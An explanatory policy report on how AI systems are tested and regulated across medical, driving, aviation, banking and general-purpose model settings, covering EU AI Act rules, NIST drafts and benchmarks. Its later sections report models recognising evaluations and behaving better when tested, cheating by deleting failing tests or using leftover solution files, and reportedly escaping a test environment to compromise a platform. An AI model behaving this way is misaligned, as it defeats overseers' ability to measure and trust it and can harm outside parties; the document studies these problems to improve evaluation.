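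The need for consent rules out a randomised trial of driverless cars before launch, but not necessarily afterwards. A taxi company could randomly send a driverless or a human-driven car to each passenger who agreed. At the injury rates in Waymo's comparison, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 with driverless cars, enough to show a clear difference. Detecting an improvement of only 20% would take about 94 million miles per group. Randomisation would remove doubts about whether the human benchmark comes from streets like those the taxis use. But the experiment would include pedestrians and cyclists who hadn't agreed to it, so the company would first need good evidence of safety from simulation and test tracks.

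Software updates complicate testing in both fields. If a developer updates its mammogram software every three months, the software will have changed eight times by the end of a two-year follow-up. The developer can test each new version on thousands of stored mammograms overnight, and a self-driving vehicle company can do the same with simulated scenarios, but collecting new results from real use takes much longer.

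### If each field used the other's tests

Under the medical protocol, a self-driving car company would collect images of streets, have experts mark the pedestrians, and report the system's sensitivity. A sensitivity of 99.9% would be extraordinary for mammography, but a taxi that passes 500 pedestrians a day would overlook one every two days. The miss might be harmless if the system lost sight of someone on the pavement for a fraction of a second, or fatal if it failed to detect someone in the road until the moment of impact, but both would lower the sensitivity figure by the same amount.

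Specificity is also misleading when compared across sectors. A loss of up to 5 percentage points was acceptable in the British mammography study, but for a car the same loss could mean braking unnecessarily at one in 20 empty crossings.

If a medical company followed the driving protocol, it would write a safety case, test its software on simulated patients, and rely on incident reports after launch. Engineers understand how a car brakes on a wet road well enough to simulate it, but they do not understand how every early tumour looks as well as that, so simulated mammograms would mostly contain the kinds of tumour the designers already knew about. Testing on a set of difficult scenarios would also not show how many healthy women the software would recall in ordinary use.

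Incident reports would make the problem worse, because a missed cancer seldom looks like a malfunction. Suppose 80 of the 10,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The programme would then miss 24 cancers instead of 16, but few if any of the extra eight would prompt a report.

### Do the same features explain aviation and banking?

These comparisons could simply be a way of justifying what the two fields already do. Aviation and banking provide a check.

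| Feature | AI in an aircraft | A bank's credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | A flight hour | A loan |
| Rarity of serious harm | Extremely rare | Defaults are fairly common |
| When an error comes to light | Often at once | Months or years later, and never for refused applicants |
| Human between output and harm | Usually a pilot | Sometimes a loan officer |
| Effect of output on the next input | Large if the system controls the aircraft | The bank sees repayments only from people it lends to |
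| Comparison | The safety level of existing aircraft | Actual repayments and other models |
| Consent | Passengers, but not people on the ground | Borrowers apply for credit but rarely choose the model |
| Updates | Tightly controlled | Recalibration as the economy changes |
| Test these features predict | Evidence about design, plus simulation | Tests on past loans, then monitoring |

Aviation fits the prediction well. Certification guidance for large aircraft calls for each kind of catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would require 1,000 aircraft to each fly ten hours a day for about 820 years without such a failure. The industry therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers design and check a system.

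For ordinary software, that evidence includes tracing each requirement to particular lines of code. This does not work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from its training data. SAE International's 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards could not be used reliably for AI. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the technology company Daedalean have studied whether developers could give performance guarantees for neural networks instead.

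SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, is due in June 2027.

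In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and a second proposal would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA is starting with systems in which a person can catch mistakes. This is more cautious than the approach to driverless taxis, which already operate without such a person.

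Banking also fits the prediction, with one exception. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes testing a model on data that developers did not use to build it, including data from a later period. After launch, banks compare the model's predictions with what happened, a process called outcomes analysis.

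Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default. If defaults were independent, the total would usually fall between about 173 and 227. A total of 260 would mean that the model or the economy had changed enough for the bank to investigate. Defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the bank could not attribute the whole difference to a bad model.

A bank cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so good results among approved borrowers give little evidence of whether the model turned away reliable people. Mammograms read as normal pose a similar but easier problem, because doctors can wait to see whether cancer develops.

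The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. This resembles the work of an outside assessor, but a bank's own staff can do it.

As an exception, a bank may sometimes use a model before validating it, for example to meet an urgent business need. The Federal Reserve recommends limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in such cases. None of the eight features explains this exception well, so the list needs a ninth, which is whether someone can limit or undo the harm. A bank can cap lending through a new model and absorb the losses, but an airline cannot do anything comparable with an untested flight control system. The argument is weaker for people wrongly refused credit, but the guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences and does not focus on these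 applicants.

The features are a better guide to how a sector tests than to how strict its rules are. The banking guidance is most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism" by itself. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use these technologies.

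### The case for a common core

Sectors that need different tests can still share some rules. The European Parliament and Council list risks that AI brings to many products, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks and a lack of transparency. A horizontal standard can define these terms once and require confidence intervals, records of training data and a justified choice of metric. A company that sells image recognition to both hospitals and carmakers could then reuse part of its work. Horizontal rules also cover products such as hiring software, which may have no specialist safety regulator.

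Logging shows where the common core should stop. JRC suggests that a horizontal standard could require basic information such as the time, the software version and the user's actions, which investigators would want after a car crash or a missed cancer. But JRC accepts that such a standard may not be able to list every event that each system should record. A car's log might need to include the distance to a cyclist several times a second, while a hospital's might need to include whether the radiologist saw the software's warning.

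The argument for sector law is that general requirements leave out the hardest choices, such as what to count, what to compare it with and how long to wait for the result. Specialists in each sector are better placed to make these choices. New York's bias audits show the risk of applying one metric to products with different uses.

Sector law can also reduce duplication. Before the AI Act became law, COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, argued that AI-enabled devices should have to meet only the requirements in the Act that medical device law did not already cover. This would save its members money, but the principle is reasonable, because a manufacturer should not have to prove the same thing twice when two laws word it differently.

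However, someone first has to find the gaps in sector rules. The vehicle cybersecurity rules, for example, do not specifically deal with poisoned training data. Sector regulators may know much more about brakes or biopsies than about machine learning. The best division is probably a short common core of requirements for AI-specific risks, with the tests and thresholds set in sector standards.

### The EU's compromise

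Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws, alongside the product's own law. For products covered by Section B laws, most of the Act does not apply directly, and lawmakers are supposed to build corresponding requirements into the sector's rules. The 2026 amendment changed how some products fit into this system.

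| Product | Position in December 2026 | How the high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Section A, with a proposal to move them | Directly, from August 2028 |
| Machinery | Moved from Section A to Section B | Through new machinery requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | Section B | Through vehicle law, with no deadline in the amendment |

The rules for machinery keep much of the common core. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must offer a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity. A maker of factory robots would deal mainly with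 one law but could use the same technical standards as other industries.

The obligation for aviation is weaker. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements "into account". It can therefore adapt them to aircraft, but it can also adopt fewer of them than it will have to under the machinery regulation.

The amendment also lets EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, and it reuses many of the Act's existing conditions for such tests. One is that participants give informed consent. This suits a study of hiring software, but a driverless car also affects pedestrians whom nobody can ask, and it is unclear whether the rule counts them as participants. The amendment does not carry over another condition, that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, presumably because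 nobody can undo a car's swerve.

For Section A products, the amendment provides other ways to reduce duplication. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where sector law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that particular requirements of the Act can be limited. It must also ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with both sets of rules. Assessors will have separate codes for product laws and for types of technology, such as image processing or generative AI. Someone assessing mammogram software needs to understand both medical devices and image models, and an authority can use the codes to record both kinds of expertise.

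Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. That fairly describes the postponed deadlines, but the machinery change alters which law a manufacturer has to follow.

### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices may be the next products to move to Section B. The European Commission proposed the transfer on 16 December 2025 to create a leaner framework, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, explains that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to these devices directly. The Commission would keep the power to adopt specific rules later, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law. The European Parliament was due to vote on the wider reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's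 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in this way. Its members could lose assessment work if the requirements disappear, just as device makers could save money. But its concern is reasonable, because a power to write rules for medical devices later is weaker than the duty to write rules for machinery by a fixed date.

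Medical device law already requires clinical evidence and, for most diagnostic software, an outside assessment. Diagnostic AI is therefore a good candidate for sector rules, provided they include what the AI Act would have added, such as documenting a system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. If the Commission moves medical devices to Section B before replacing that requirement, manufacturers could have less reason to collect subgroup results, which public documents on AI devices already tend to omit.

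## How can a general-purpose model be tested when its use is not fixed?

Sector tests start from what a product is for. A company that sells mammogram software has to state its intended use, and a driverless taxi has an operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. A general-purpose model has neither. The same model may draft a lease and repair a website, and its developer doesn't know which job matters to a particular customer. An organisation can build a test for its own use of the model, or evaluators can give every model the same fixed tasks, though the results may not apply to other tasks.

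Nobody can list most of what might go wrong with a model that accepts almost any text. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) contrasts such a model with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier's developer can list most of its possible failures because it takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer.

### NIST's outline: concepts instead of methods

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a future standard on testing and begins by distinguishing four terms that people often use interchangeably. The table applies them to a housing association that wants a chatbot built on a general-purpose model to handle tenants' repair requests.

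| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging something against documented criteria, by any suitable method | Comparing three companies' chatbots |
| Verification | Checking that a product meets its specification | Does it log every request, as the contract requires? |
| Validation | Checking that a product meets the needs of its intended use | Do tenants get the right repair? |
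| Testing | Measuring a defined characteristic by a repeatable procedure | Scoring its answers to 1,000 past requests |

By these definitions, nobody can validate a general-purpose model on its own, because validation requires a known use. The developer can test the model and verify it against a specification, but validation has to wait until someone like the housing association has a specific use for it. NIST also points out that the developer rarely knows how customers will use the model, and the people who do know rarely have the developer's technical knowledge.

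According to the outline, formal proofs are generally impossible for large models, many results will be probabilities, and results go out of date. Some objectives, such as ethical behaviour, may never be fully testable. NIST wants evaluators to report what they could not measure as well as what they could. It also warns against measuring the wrong thing. For example, an organisation that tested only the model's security would miss weaknesses in the servers around it.

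NIST doesn't specify particular tests because it thinks the field is changing too quickly. An assessor could use the standard to check whether the housing association had set clear objectives and chosen suitable methods, but not whether its chatbot was good enough.

### Building a test for one use

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a more practical draft, announced on 7 August and open to comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations use "Events" and "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts they want to measure. Marks (2026) names the framework's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The housing association might apply them as follows.

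1. **Articulate and organize.** The association writes down its objectives. Emergencies must reach a person at once, ordinary repairs must go to the right trade, and tenants must be able to use the chatbot without help.
2. **Define and construct.** It turns each objective into something measurable and prepares the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and records the results.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision it has to make.

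| Block | Event | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Replaying 300 past emergency messages | Labels written by staff | 291 passed to a person |
| Choosing the right trade | Replaying 1,000 past requests | Records of who did the repair | 880 correct |
| Ease of use | Two-week trial with 60 tenants | Survey and telephone records | 41 managed without calling |

The fourth stage matters most here. The chatbot recognised 97% of the emergencies. At that rate, if tenants report 500 emergencies a year, it would miss about 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. Suppose staff read the nine failures and find that seven tenants had described a smell of rotten eggs without mentioning gas. The association could then add a filter that sends such messages straight to a person, and test the whole system again on new messages.

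A test like this provides evidence about the actual use, which no general score can. Marks welcomes the flexibility and notes that the draft cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. But the flexibility also makes results hard to compare. Another association with easier objectives could report a better result for a worse chatbot, and neither result would help a third association choose between the chatbots. The organisation that uses the model also has to do the hardest work, and it may have no one who knows how.

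### Testing the model with benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so everyone can run the same test. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing and running benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft describes benchmarks as most suitable for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time. A benchmark would therefore suit sorting repair requests much better than calming an angry tenant.

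*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the EU, wrote the guide for outside evaluators. It recommends that they first define the ability they want to measure and explain why the benchmark measures it. If another model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

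Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to find out what a model can really do, which is called elicitation. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, they may find settings that happen to suit those questions. The Network therefore suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. The smaller final test makes the score less precise: with a score of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 percentage points on 500 questions but ±7 on 125. The Network treats its percentages as a starting point, since a smaller share is enough for tuning on a very large benchmark.

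The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires certain evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the result is sound under the test conditions) and external validity (the result carries over to real conditions).

### ISO/IEC 42119 and AILuminate

The ISO/IEC 42119 series applies software testing methods to AI. Part 2, the published overview, builds on the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards, and Part 7, on red teaming, is an early-stage project. SC 42 has also worked on parts about verification and validation and about the quality of systems that generate text. Software testing offers useful practices, such as planning tests and recording defects, but Hugging Face warned NIST in 2025 that software testing traditionally checks fixed outputs against a specification. A question put to a language model may have several acceptable answers.

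AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, goes further than these documents by giving each system a grade. It sends prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and uses other models to check whether each response breaks its rules. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. All but the top grade depend on a comparison with a reference system based on existing models. The last column assumes that 2% of the reference system's responses break the rules.

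| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough for a children's tutor. If MLCommons chose a safer reference system, a model's grade could drop even if the model hadn't changed.

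In the first results, from December 2024, no system was graded Excellent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were graded Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o Good, and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, Poor. Developers have since replaced these models, so the grades don't apply to current products. Version 1.0 used only single prompts, so it did not test whether a model's responses become less safe during a long conversation.

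### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

There is often little evidence that benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half aimed to measure something vague or disputed, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". A benchmark can still be useful without a perfect definition, but its score then supports a claim about the tasks, not about reasoning in general. Hugging Face recommends a simple check, which is to reorder the answer options or replace multiple choice with blanks to fill in, and see whether the model does about as well, as it should if it understands the subject.

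Even a benchmark based on real work can fail. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

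These two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model can solve 400 of the 500 problems, but faulty tests reject 40 of its solutions. Its score falls from 80% to 72%. If it has also memorised the answers to 30 problems it could not have solved, it scores 78%, which is close to its true ability only by accident. Another model with the same ability and no memorised answers would score 6 points lower. Memorising also helps a model pass the faulty tests, because a copy of the original fix passes even when the tests reject other correct fixes.

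A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the setup. The test puts a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Astra therefore trails Fable on the standard setup, and its 100% can't be compared fairly with Fable's performance unless Fable also has an adapted setup. Both of Astra's scores are valid, but the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapted score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support.

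An average score also doesn't show how consistently a system performs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. Suppose two AI agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, so its owner can give the remaining 30 to a person. The second has a 70% chance on every task, so it would complete any given task five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A single run would give the two agents similar scores. The Princeton study used few benchmarks, but its recommendation to repeat each task does not depend on the exact size of the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability.

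### When the model recognises the test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83 and people achieved 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones may well do better.

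Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but even a partial change could distort a safety grade. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of ordinary responses but only 0.1% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the test prompts. Its measured rate would be

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%.

With the reference rate in the AILuminate example, it would be graded Good instead of Fair.

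Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The Network advises evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result. But a model may detect a test without writing that it has, and researchers are still looking for a way to measure that. Using more realistic prompts and comparing test results with records from actual use should help.

### What a testing standard would have to fix

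Evaluators should report each score with the exact model version, prompts, tools, safeguards and reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering). They should also name the company hosting the model, because it may run a compressed version that performs worse. Internet access needs particular care, since a model may look up the answers. Models also cheat by deleting tests they fail or using solution files left in the test environment. Isolating the test environment also protects outsiders. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform. Evaluators who adapt the setup to one model should publish the standard result beside the adapted one.

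**Sampling and uncertainty.** NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Repeating the same questions gives a precise estimate of the former but can never fully settle the latter. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. Let B be the variance in the model's success rate between questions, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. The standard errors are approximately

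benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

generalised accuracy: √(B/n + W/nk).

For 200 questions with ten attempts each, B = 0.10 and W = 0.06, the 95% interval is about ±1.1 percentage points for performance on those questions and ±4.5 for performance on similar questions. Even unlimited attempts would only narrow the wider interval to about ±4.4, so an evaluator who wants to generalise needs more questions. Those questions must also be a fair sample, which is doubtful if they were chosen because they were easy to collect.

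NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer choosing between them for new work would have little reason to prefer the higher-scoring one. NIST also proposes a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is, which can give narrower uncertainty intervals but requires more assumptions.

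Keeping test questions secret from developers prevents models from memorising them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST had launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on such secret questions. CDO Magazine reports that organisations can submit their own datasets and see how leading models perform on them. This could suit the housing association, although the programme is starting with models that handle both images and text.

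Secret questions make errors harder to find, because outsiders cannot check the answer key. A standard could require evaluators to have a sample of the questions independently audited and to publish the questions once they stop using them. Evaluators have much less reason to keep the method secret, and outsiders need it to judge what a pass means. Yet the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

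Test results can go out of date within months. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, one had scored 100%. Once several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it is "saturated" and no longer shows which of them is better. Leaked questions and new model versions also make old results less useful. Every result should therefore come with a date and a list of what would make it invalid, and every benchmark should have a rule for when to retire it. NIST's templates for model documentation would be a good place for this information.

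### Is it too early to standardise?

The argument for waiting is that a committee could make a bad test official for years. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, supported NIST's decision to offer a framework instead of prescribing methods. Its members have an interest in avoiding compulsory tests, but the short life of recent benchmarks supports their argument. Hugging Face also praised NIST's approach and wanted the standard to recognise other kinds of evaluation, including studies of a system's effects in use.

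But Hugging Face also asked for considerable detail, including accepted thresholds for validity and reliability, regular checks for leaked questions, and criteria for retiring benchmarks. It cited research in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found in public sources, and performance fell by 15% without this leakage. If that fall applies only to the affected questions, it would change an overall score by less than half a percentage point. Even that small change could reverse the order of two closely matched models, and leakage may be much worse on other benchmarks.

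The Princeton researchers argue that tools for measuring reliability are ready now. NIST (2026) also described a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations after members of the International Network met industry and technical experts in December 2025. Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies and governments already use test results to make decisions. NIST says people consulted about its standards work repeatedly asked for faster progress, partly to prevent countries and industries from adopting incompatible rules.

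The two sides are mostly arguing about different parts of a standard. It is too early to set one benchmark and pass mark for every general-purpose model, and doing so may never make sense for a model with no fixed use. But a standard can already require repeated trials, confidence intervals, a full description of the setup and an expiry date, since these remain useful when the benchmark changes. The Frontier Model Forum suggested putting separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models in an appendix, which a committee could perhaps revise more often than the main text. Models have developed faster than NIST's testing standard. At the end of July 2026, a year after publishing the outline, NIST had still not released a full draft.
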